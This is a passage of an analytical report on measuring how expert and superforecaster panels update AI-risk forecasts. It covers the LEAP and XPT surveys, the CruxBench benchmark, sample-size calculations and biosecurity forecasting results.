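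The medians in FRI's 2023 study moved by almost these amounts, from 25% to 20% and from 0.10% to 0.12%. Regression to the mean is probably not the reason, because FRI chose the two camps before it took their starting forecasts, so there was no special reason for those forecasts to err toward the extremes. At least one skeptic, whom FRI chose for an answer below 1% in the XPT, began the new project at 3%, though the new question was also broader. Regression to the mean would be a serious problem for a panel that sorted its members into camps by their Wave 1 answers and then measured change from the same answers. Such a panel should sort people by one baseline and measure change from the other.

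Regression to the mean may also explain a little of McDiarmid's results. Whether a result "should" lower someone's confidence depended partly on their first answer, so people whose first answer was too high by chance were more likely to land in the top row of the table, and then to give a lower answer later anyway. This can't explain a fall of 35 points, but the reverse effect may account for some of the 12-point rise in the bottom row.

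Rounding distorts measured changes near zero. If a panelist's view rises from 1.4% to 1.6% and they round to whole percentages, the survey records a rise from 1% to 2%. That is 0.70 in log odds, about five times the true change. A rise from 25% to 26% is only 0.05. An answer of 0% is worse, because its log odds are minus infinity and the analyst has to substitute another number. A panelist who goes from 1% to 0% has moved by 2.3 if the analyst substitutes 0.1%, and by 4.6 if the analyst substitutes 0.01%. In a camp of thirty, the choice of substitute could determine the slope. McDiarmid replaced 0% with 0.25%. For catastrophe forecasts, it would be better to let people enter small decimals or odds, and to publish the slope under two substitutes for 0%.

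A median can also stay the same when everyone's forecast changes. In 2023 the skeptics' median forecast barely changed, although five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs. This will happen most with cruxes that point in different directions for different people, such as the one on 15% world growth, where ten participants said a yes would make them more worried and eight said it would make them less worried. If that growth occurred and they all changed their views as they had said they would, the slope would be 1 but the median might hardly change. A panel's report should therefore at least give the number of matched respondents who raised, lowered and kept their forecasts.

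### How many matched respondents the test needs

The number of people needed to detect an average change is roughly

n ≈ 7.84σ² / δ²

where δ is the average change in log odds and σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. Take σ as 1, which means that someone at 5% could easily be at 2% or 12.5% next time. If σ were 0.5, all the counts below would fall to a quarter.

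The two people from FRI's 2023 report, who put the risk at 25% and 1%, each gave a 20% chance that the answer to their crux question would be yes. We can imagine two camps, one made up of people like the first and the other of people like the second.

| Expected move | Answer, and its chance | Change in log odds | Matched respondents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 29.7% | No, 80% | +0.24 | 140 |
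| 25% to 6.2% | Yes, 20% | −1.62 | 3 |
| 1% to 0.41% | No, 80% | −0.90 | 10 |
| 1% to 3.37% | Yes, 20% | +1.24 | 5 |

The formula is rough when it gives only a handful of people, because it treats σ as known. A proper calculation for the move from 1% to 3.37% gives seven or eight people, and with so few, one typing error could spoil the result. The figure of 140 people is more reliable, and it matters most for the concerned camp, since they expected the answer to be no. Distinguishing a camp that moved all the way to 29.7% from one that moved half as far would take about 560 people.

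The formula also works in the other direction, to find the smallest average rise that a camp of a given size could reliably detect.

| Matched respondents | Starting at 25% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 44% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 60 | 32% | 1.4% |
| 140 | 29.7% | 1.3% |
| 264 | 28% | 1.2% |

Each camp had eleven people in 2023, and 264 people answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8 of LEAP. If a camp of thirty shows no clear movement after an answer that most of its members expected, the organisers learn very little, and they can't conclude that the camp ignored the evidence.

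The regression makes better use of a small panel than a comparison of averages, because it draws on differences between people. If expected updates have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the panel and contain no noise, about 31 people are enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0. Distinguishing 1 from 0.5 takes about 125. Pooling several cruxes also helps, but five cruxes answered by thirty people don't give 150 independent observations, because a person who is slow to react to one will probably be slow to react to the others.

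A panel with tens of people per camp therefore has even more reason to favor cruxes whose *likely* answer would change people's views a lot. It should publish the slope with its margin of error instead of a verdict.

### What would have happened anyway

Forecasts drift between waves whether or not a crux resolves, so measuring an update requires a comparison group. The easiest one to use is the panelists who expected no update. Suppose forty people said that a yes would take them from 5% to 10%, a rise of 0.75 in log odds, and their forecasts in fact rose by 0.50. Thirty others said a yes wouldn't change their view, and their forecasts rose by 0.20. The difference of 0.30 is about 40% of the expected update, compared with 67% before subtracting the second group's rise. However, people who expect no update often differ from the others in ways that affect the comparison. In 2023 many of them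 were skeptics, who may also be less affected by AI news in general.

Another comparison uses questions that the crux shouldn't affect. If panelists also raise their estimates for nuclear war or an asteroid impact, they may have become gloomier in general or started to use the scale differently. Organisers should pick these questions beforehand. Pandemics would be a poor choice for most AI cruxes, because many people believe AI could help someone cause a pandemic.

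The short surveys on random dates measure both the effect of the survey itself and how much opinion moves when nothing in particular has happened. If views typically change by 0.4 between two ordinary waves and by 0.45 across the crux's resolution, resolving the crux had almost no effect. Panels can also copy McDiarmid and give a random subset of members no conditional questions, in case predicting an update makes people feel obliged to carry it out.

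*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in September by the University of Chicago and FRI, shows how much the comparison with random dates can matter. It tests whether language models can think of good cruxes. The ultimate questions were 293 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved on the betting site Polymarket. For each one, the team picked a window of up to 30 days, gave a model news articles from before the window, and asked it for one crux that would resolve within the window. Another model worked out whether and when the crux had resolved. The team then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after.

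They measured each price change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a price that goes from p to p′, this is

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

in bits. It is zero when the price doesn't move. Unlike the fall in entropy, it can't be negative, which matters when news makes people less sure. If a scandal takes a candidate from 90% to 50%, entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so by that measure the news had negative value, while the KL divergence is 0.74. A market has only one history, so nobody can see what the price would have done after the other answer. But averaged over the possible answers, the KL divergence equals the crux's value of information (VOI), provided that today's price is the average of the possible later ones. The team checked this condition on 2,088 price changes and it held closely.

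Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the eight models, averaging 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. A randomly chosen hour in the same window scored 0.007. For a question at 50%, 0.016 bits is a move of about 7 points and 0.007 bits is a move of about 5. The other five models weren't reliably better than random timing. The best hour in each window, picked in hindsight, scored 0.129, but no forecaster could expect to reach that because some of the largest moves were noise or complete surprises.

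Nearly half of the 0.016 also appears at random hours, so without that comparison Dai and colleagues might have credited all of it to the cruxes. The result becomes outdated quickly as a measure of AI, because the team could only use models that didn't already know the outcomes. Scores had a correlation of 0.90 with Epoch AI's index of general ability, so the models of December 2026 would probably do better.

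One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. When French police arrested two suspects, the market price rose from about 24% to about 43%. A crux about an arrest scored 0.135 bits. A crux that required both an arrest and charges resolved four days later and scored 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted. Likewise, a panel that took its only baseline just before the formal resolution would wrongly conclude that nobody had responded.

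About 64% of the models' cruxes resolved no simply because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. Nothing happens on the deadline itself, and prices barely move that day. Panels will often face this, since many cruxes about AI danger depend on whether something alarming will happen by 2030. A panelist who expected a no to be reassuring should become a little calmer each year the event doesn't happen, so the comparison has to run from the original baseline to the deadline, not from one wave to the next.

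CruxBench can't replace the regression. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news may arrive within the same two days. The market data also don't include what any trader expected to think.

### A test that needs no conditional forecasts

Organisers who never recorded conditional forecasts can still learn something from repeated answers to one question. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposes a test that uses only the sequence of a person's forecasts. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so uncertainty is greatest at 50%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. Learning that changes a person's forecast should, on average, also make them surer. For anyone who follows the rules of probability, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

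For example, someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%, where the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Chance | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails first | 50% | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

Average movement is 0.25 × 0.3125 + 0.25 × 0.3125 + 0.50 × 0.0625 = 0.1875. The forecaster always ends up certain, so uncertainty also falls by 0.1875.

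An invented panelist puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 12%, 4%, 11% and 5% in five waves. Movement is 0.0198 and uncertainty hasn't fallen. A single case like this proves little, because a rational person may sometimes receive a run of contradictory news. If the whole panel shows this pattern, its members are overreacting or their answers are noisy. Noise always pushes the result in this direction, because errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the average movement from one forecast to the next.

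Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% larger than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved too much in the first half of the year also tended to do so in the second half, so a panel could identify these members and check whether they account for a change in the average. Reporting errors alone could explain the 20% only if people near 50% routinely misstated their own views by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Errors that large may be plausible on AI risk, since an hour's thought moved the concerned camp's median conditional forecast on one question from 37% to 17%.

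The test tolerates gaps, since someone who skips a wave or is surveyed only twice a year still satisfies the equality if they update properly. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence altogether can also satisfy it. A panelist who answers 5% in every wave passes, because they show no movement and no fall in uncertainty. The test can therefore detect a panel that moves too much, but it is nearly useless for telling whether people failed to respond to a crux.

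The test also needs a lot of movement in forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when the squared changes across the dataset add up to at least 3. If LEAP's 264 matched respondents typically changed a risk forecast by five percentage points, each change would contribute 0.0025, and the panel would need about 1,200 changes, or five repeats of the question. With typical changes of one point, it would need 30,000. A version that uses entropy and KL divergence gives more weight to small probabilities and would suit a panel of skeptics better.

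At LEAP, the test may be best used on nearer-term questions with numerical answers. When people forecast a quantity, the squared change in their expected value should on average equal the fall in their forecast's variance. For example, when experts forecast the share of U.S. work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, their median entries were 9% for the 25th percentile, 18% for the middle value and 28% for the 75th percentile. If panelists' uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped and their middle value typically moves ten points by the next time FRI asks, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles should shrink from 19 points to about 13. If it stays at 19, the panelists are changing their minds without becoming more certain. FRI could check this with answers it already collects.

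## How panel forecasts have moved from wave to wave

FRI has published one comparison of how the same LEAP members answered a question about AI's future importance at two dates. It gives a first idea of how much AI experts' and superforecasters' views change in nine months. FRI has published no conditional forecasts for that question, so nobody can compare expected updates with actual ones.

### The Technological Richter Scale question

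In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked panelists how AI's net impact on human society by the end of 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. They divided 100% probability among six levels of Nate Silver's scale, which is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale it is modeled on.

| Level | Name | FRI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
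| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

A panelist's expected level is the average of the six levels, weighted by the probabilities they gave. Someone who gives 50% each to Levels 7 and 9 has an expected level of 8, the same as someone who is certain of Level 8.

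The Forecasting Research Institute compared people who had answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The level names give a rough sense of how large these changes are. A technology of the decade should come along about once in 10 years and a technology of the century about once in 100, so each level is ten times rarer than the one below. On that reading, experts went from expecting a once-in-72-years technology to expecting a once-in-115-years one, superforecasters from once in 32 years to once in 78, and the public from once in 15 to once in 18.

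By spring 2026, superforecasters' forecasts had reached the level of the experts' forecasts from the previous summer. The gap between the two groups halved, while both moved further from the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what AI systems had achieved over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Superforecasters therefore had more to correct than experts did. The public had just as much to correct but hardly moved, perhaps because fewer of them follow AI closely enough to notice they had been wrong.

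Most of the individual movement does not show in the averages. FRI reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level.

It is unclear whether those percentages cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters or the public as well. If individual changes follow a bell curve, the percentages fit an average rise of a little under 0.1 levels, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The average rise among the 264 was more than 0.2 levels, so either the percentages include the public or a minority of the 264 made very large increases.

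With a spread of 0.9 levels, chance could shift the average of about 200 experts by 0.12 in either direction, and the average of 60 superforecasters by 0.23. Both groups rose by more than that, so both rises are probably real. It is less certain that superforecasters rose more than experts, because the difference between the two rises is only about one and a half times its standard error.

### Where the probability went

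In Wave 1, the average expert gave 37% to Level 7 or below, 31% to Level 8 and 32% to Levels 9 and 10 together. In Wave 8, the figures were 30%, 35% and 35%. So experts took seven points away from the lower levels and put four of them on Level 8. For the most part they became surer that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, and only slightly more inclined to think it will rival the Industrial Revolution. (These figures cover everyone who answered each wave, so a small part of the change may come from who answered.)

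The modal answers, meaning the level each person thought most likely, changed more. Among the experts who answered both times, the share whose modal answer was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was "technology of the decade" in Wave 1, at 38%, and "technology of the century" in Wave 8, at 43%.

Modal answers exaggerate small changes. Suppose a panelist gives 33% to Level 7 ("decade") and 32% to Level 8 ("century"), with the rest spread over the other levels. If they move two points from Level 7 to Level 8, their modal answer changes but their expected level rises by only 0.02. Some of the experts who joined the "century" group may also have moved down from Level 9 or 10. Anyone quoting the rise from 38% to 53% should also quote the 0.20.

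These results don't show whether the panel became more worried. In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters said AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive. The superforecasters, the more optimistic group, had raised their estimates of AI's impact the most.

No one can link the rise to a particular event either, though the written explanations might help. If FRI's percentages apply to the 264 people, about 70 of them moved by more than one level, and a researcher could read in an afternoon what they wrote both times.

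### Who was missing the second time

At most 135 of the experts and superforecasters who answered Wave 1 were missing from the comparison. The exact number is unclear because the published counts don't quite agree. Murphy and colleagues write that expert completions fell by 23% after Wave 1. Since 277 experts completed LEAP's second wave, that would put about 360 in Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves. The percentage does fit if it covers every group, because Wave 2 had 1,357 respondents in all. That would put about 1,760 in Wave 1, out of 1,799 people who completed at least one of the three.

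After the early drop, the losses seem to have been steady. Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by another 4% between Waves 2 and 3. Policy specialists, the largest group of experts, had the biggest loss, at 7.2%, and economists the smallest, at 1.7%. Starting from the 335 experts and superforecasters in Wave 2, a loss of 4% per wave leaves 262 by Wave 8, close to the 264 whom FRI could match. At the same rate, another eight waves would leave about 190. This projection is rough because people who skip a wave sometimes come back, but it suggests that FRI should compare as many answers as it can in the next year.

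The experts who left don't seem to have started out with unusual views. The published probabilities imply an average between 7.8 and 7.9 for all Wave 1 experts, assuming the 32% they placed on Levels 9 and 10 was split between the two in the same proportions as in Wave 8. The experts who came back had started at 7.86.

The missing people would have to have lowered their estimates by nearly half a level to cancel out the rise. That seems unlikely in a year when estimates rose among experts, superforecasters and the public, so it is fairly safe to say that the panel's estimates rose, but not by how much.

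### The risk baseline

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, is the starting point for measuring changes in views of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists for the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe if progress by 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. It defined a global catastrophe as an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI later published forecasts that did not depend on the pace of progress.

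| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both explained in writing that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

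These conditional updates are large compared with those in FRI's 2023 study. In that study, the answer both camps expected on the best convergent question would have moved the median concerned participant from 25% to 22.8%. Here, learning that progress had been rapid would double the median expert's forecast for 2100, and learning that it had been slow would more than halve it. About 15 matched respondents would be enough to detect either change if everyone updated as they said they would.

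FRI also asked about the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put it at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 5 points of risk from other causes by 2100 in both cases, though medians don't subtract exactly. If FRI repeats both questions, that remainder could serve as a comparison, since the speed of AI progress should hardly affect it.

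### What the figures imply about the moderate scenario

The summary of LEAP's Wave 9 gives no catastrophe forecast for the moderate scenario. This omission matters because in Wave 1 the average expert expected 49% of the panel to choose that scenario in 2030, compared with 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one.

The averaging rule allows a rough estimate of the forecast for the moderate scenario. Suppose an expert's answers match the medians and she uses the vote shares as her probabilities. For 2100, the slow scenario contributes 0.28 × 2% = 0.56 points of her 5% forecast, and the rapid scenario contributes 0.23 × 10% = 2.3 points. The other 2.14 points must come from the moderate scenario, which has a probability of 0.49, so her forecast for that scenario is about 4.4%. The same calculation for 2050 gives about 1.2%.

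A moderate result would therefore cut her 2050 forecast from 2% to 1.2% and leave her 2100 forecast almost unchanged. This would make sense if she thinks moderate progress delays the danger more than it removes it. But the pattern could equally come from the method, which combines medians from different people with vote shares that may not be probabilities. To detect the expected change after a moderate result, FRI would need nearly 400 matched respondents for the 2100 forecast and fewer than 30 for the 2050 forecast. FRI could settle this by asking for the moderate forecast directly.

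The same arithmetic limits the probability this expert can give to rapid progress. Her 0.3% forecast for 2030 must equal the sum of what the scenarios contribute. If she thinks a moderate world is at least as dangerous as a slow one, she can't put the chance of rapid progress above about 24%. That is close to the 23% vote share, which suggests that the vote share didn't wildly overstate what experts believed, although this checks only one imaginary person.

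### How the forecasts become testable

In December 2030, FRI will ask the panel which scenario best matches AI's progress. It can then ask each person for their risk forecast again and compare it with what they said in Wave 9 about the risk in that scenario.

It would be better to use the conditional forecast that matches each expert's own vote. An expert who thinks progress was rapid has no reason to adopt the forecast she gave for moderate progress just because the panel voted "moderate". FRI would learn more by checking whether she moved toward the 10% she gave for rapid progress.

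The forecasts for 2030 can't be used in this test, because the deadline arrives at the same time as the vote and there is nothing left to forecast. The forecasts for 2100 need a small correction. They include the risk before 2031, which by then will have passed without a catastrophe if there is still a panel to survey. The forecast an expert should hold in January 2031 is

(forecast for 2100 − forecast for 2030) / (1 − forecast for 2030)

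In a rapid world, the median figures give (10% − 1%) / 99% = 9.1%. Without the correction, a panel that moved exactly as it had predicted would appear to have covered only about 86% of the expected distance in log odds.

If FRI asks panelists each year for their own probabilities of the three scenarios, it can work out what their risk forecasts should be without waiting until 2030. Suppose an expert starts with 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid, and her conditional forecasts for 2100 are 2%, 4.4% and 10%. If in 2027 she gives 10%, 50% and 40%, her risk forecast should rise from 5% to 6.4%. If she still answers 5%, either her conditional forecasts have changed or she hasn't connected the two beliefs, and FRI can ask her which.

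FRI may already have some of the data needed to check whether people who expected rapid progress soon also gave higher unconditional risks. It asked in Wave 8 when the rapid scenario would arrive, and Wave 9 opened eight days after Wave 8 closed. For people who answered both waves, FRI can combine their timelines with their conditional risk forecasts.

Even if experts' views change in line with their conditional forecasts, that wouldn't prove that faster progress causes more danger. Someone who imagines rapid progress by 2030 will also imagine what usually goes with it, such as weak regulation or fierce competition between companies, and their 10% includes the risk from those things. This doesn't affect a test of whether people change their views as they said they would, but it matters to a government that wants to know how much risk it would remove by slowing AI down.

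### Where the scenarios leave gaps

The rapid scenario combines AI that surpasses the best humans at mental work with robots that do household and factory jobs better than people. AI might do all of the mental work by 2030 while robots still struggle with unfamiliar kitchens. FRI tells panelists to choose the scenario that fits best overall, so many would probably vote "moderate". Yet an expert who fears cyberattacks or engineered diseases might be as worried in that world as in the rapid one. Her estimate of the risk would rise toward 10%, and FRI would compare it with the forecast she gave for a moderate world. To avoid this, FRI could ask panelists to rate mental and physical abilities separately when they vote.

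Under the definitions, a capability also counts only if an AI system can do the task for no more than an appropriate professional would have earned in the same time in 2025, and about as reliably as people who do it for a living. An AI system that could design a dangerous pathogen at fifty times a biologist's salary would not meet this standard, though a government could easily afford it.

Another gap is that the vote captures AI's abilities at a single date. If AI matched the rapid description in mid-2031, the panel would already have recorded a slower result. Any later rise in risk estimates would look like a failure to update as predicted, even though the experts would be reacting sensibly to new events. FRI could repeat the vote every year after 2030 and use the latest result.

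### Earlier evidence from Wave 9

Evidence on some Wave 9 forecasts will arrive sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. If such an event happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

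Such an event could move people in opposite directions. Some forecasters wrote that warning events would lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, and others doubted it. The first group might lower their estimate of catastrophe after an AI accident that killed 100 people, if governments responded firmly. The summary of Wave 9 gives no catastrophe forecasts conditional on a smaller disaster, so readers can't tell from it which forecasters expect to raise their estimates and which expect to lower them. The next time FRI asks about risk, it could collect this information before such a disaster happens by adding two conditional forecasts, one assuming the disaster happens and one assuming it doesn't.

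Reported cybercrime losses can be compared with the panel's forecasts each year. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert forecast $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. A total of more than $31 billion for 2026 would be weak evidence for the rapid scenario, because reported losses also depend on how many victims come forward. FRI could still use such a total to check whether panelists who expected high losses only in the rapid scenario have raised their probability of rapid progress.

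### Since Wave 9

Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI and reused the slow and rapid scenarios (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, 2026). The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. U.S. life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The panel thus expects rapid progress to bring both much longer lives and a much higher chance of catastrophe, which is another reason not to read a higher place on the Technological Richter Scale as a sign of worry.

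FRI has probably surveyed the panel again since July, given its plan for monthly waves, but Wave 10 appears to be the latest with published results. FRI has published no second round of any risk question, and when it launched its AIRO dashboard on 11 September, it still used the Wave 9 figures as the experts' view. Murphy and colleagues said the Millennium Prize question was one they might repeat after a year to see how panelists had updated. The first answers, from August and September 2025, were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and FRI has published no newer ones.

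If FRI leaves the same nine-month gap as it did for the Technological Richter Scale, it will repeat the catastrophe questions in early 2027. With 264 matched respondents whose individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, it could reliably detect an average rise in the 2100 forecast from 5% to about 5.9%. If experts' views of AI progress shift by about as much as their views of its impact did, with seven points of probability moving from the slow scenario to the rapid one, their risk forecasts should rise by only 0.07 × (10% − 2%), or about 0.6 points, to 5.6%. FRI might therefore see no clear change in the average even if every expert updated perfectly. Asking for scenario probabilities in the same wave would give it a better chance of detecting an update, because it could then check whether the experts whose probabilities had shifted the most had also raised their risk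 forecasts the most.

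## What happened when particular questions were answered

FRI has published only one round of LEAP's catastrophe forecasts, but it has collected other forecasts about AI since 2022, and several of those questions now have answers. On questions about test performance, AI usually reached the result sooner than forecasters expected. FRI has published risk estimates from the same people before and after they learned the answer for only one laboratory trial, in which AI helped less than they had expected.

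### The 2022 tournament

The XPT put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The least accurate forecasts were about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, published in September 2025, both groups had thought it unlikely that AI would do as well as it did on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

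| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A reader who had no idea in 2022 which group to trust might have put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.7%, midway between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column shows that the experts' forecasts made these results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did, which would raise the reader's estimate almost to 3%. But the four results are closely related, since a model that is good at competition mathematics will probably do well at the Olympiad too. If they count as only one result, the ratio is nearer 3 and the estimate should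 rise only to about 2.3%.

This reasoning assumes that each group's views are linked, so that a group that is right about AI tests is more likely to be right about extinction. The XPT data give little support for that. FRI compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of several risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so the data rule out a strong link but not a weak one.

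The accuracy scores also mix very different subjects, including renewable energy and nuclear weapons, which may hide a link between accuracy about AI and views of AI risk. Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Someone who expects fast technological change in general would have gained points on AI and lost them on climate.

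Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Correlating accuracy on the AI questions alone with forecasts of AI risk would be a fairer test, although each person's score would be noisy with so few questions.

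None of this shows whether anyone's view of the danger changed, because the risk forecasts in FRI's comparison come from the tournament. FRI has published no new risk forecasts from the XPT's participants as a group. Eleven of the skeptics gave new forecasts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, but they answered a broader question, and did so two years before the Olympiad result.

A superforecaster who expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 was wrong by ten years about the pace of AI, and one follow-up question in autumn 2025 would have shown whether that error changed their estimate of extinction risk. Asking all 169 people would have taken two minutes each and cost about $1,300 at LEAP's rates.

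The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI plans to check again whether accurate forecasters hold different views of long-term risk. It should also collect a new risk forecast, and forecasts conditional on the Bostrom question, well before 2030. Otherwise the baseline forecasts will be eight years old, and nobody will be able to tell which events since then changed them.

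### A test result that should have raised a risk fivefold

XPT forecasters did not state how the answer to the Olympiad gold question would change their view of the risk. FRI's next study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), recorded this in advance. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that risk would change under thirteen suppositions about what AI could do by early 2026. One was that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong.

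| Supposition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The two safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a legal requirement for sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

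Most participants didn't expect AI to match top virologists until after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025, a few months after they were questioned. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the institute's finding, with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that OpenAI's o3 model did as well as the top virologists.

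The result was therefore a red flag for these experts. By the averaging rule, they must have thought it unlikely. Someone who put the risk at 0.3% and would raise it to 1.5% after a yes can't consistently have given a yes more than a 20% chance.

FRI has published no second survey of these 68 people, so nobody knows whether their estimates rose. The expected rise was very large, at 1.62 in log odds. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1, a survey of the 46 experts could have detected an average rise to only 0.45%, a quarter of the expected rise in log odds. Few cruxes about AI are likely to produce a change that is this easy to measure.

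Some months after o3's result, FRI asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about nearly the same risk. Their median was 0.3% again, whereas it should have been around 1.5% if everyone had updated as the 46 experts said they would. This is only a hint, because the group was different and nearly two fifths of it were superforecasters. Comparing the two medians has the same weakness as comparing fresh samples of AI researchers. The later question was also slightly broader, since it counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage even if fewer people die, which should have raised the median if anything.

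People could take the result into account and still keep their estimate at 0.3%. In the 2025 study, the two safeguards brought the estimated risk back down from 1.25% to 0.4%, so anyone who believed that AI companies had since tightened their restrictions could consistently stay near 0.3%. To check for this, FRI would need to ask in the same survey which safeguards each person thought were in place.

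### A trial whose forecasters FRI asked again

The later survey is the only case with a true before-and-after comparison. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in 2025 to complete a set of laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several large language models. Before the results were known, FRI asked its 77 forecasters what share of each group would finish all three of the most important tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the forecasts with the outcome.

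| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The panel had expected language models to more than double the success rate, and learned that in mid-2025 the models had made no clear difference. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, but there were only 17 of them, so the gap between them and the superforecasters is uncertain.

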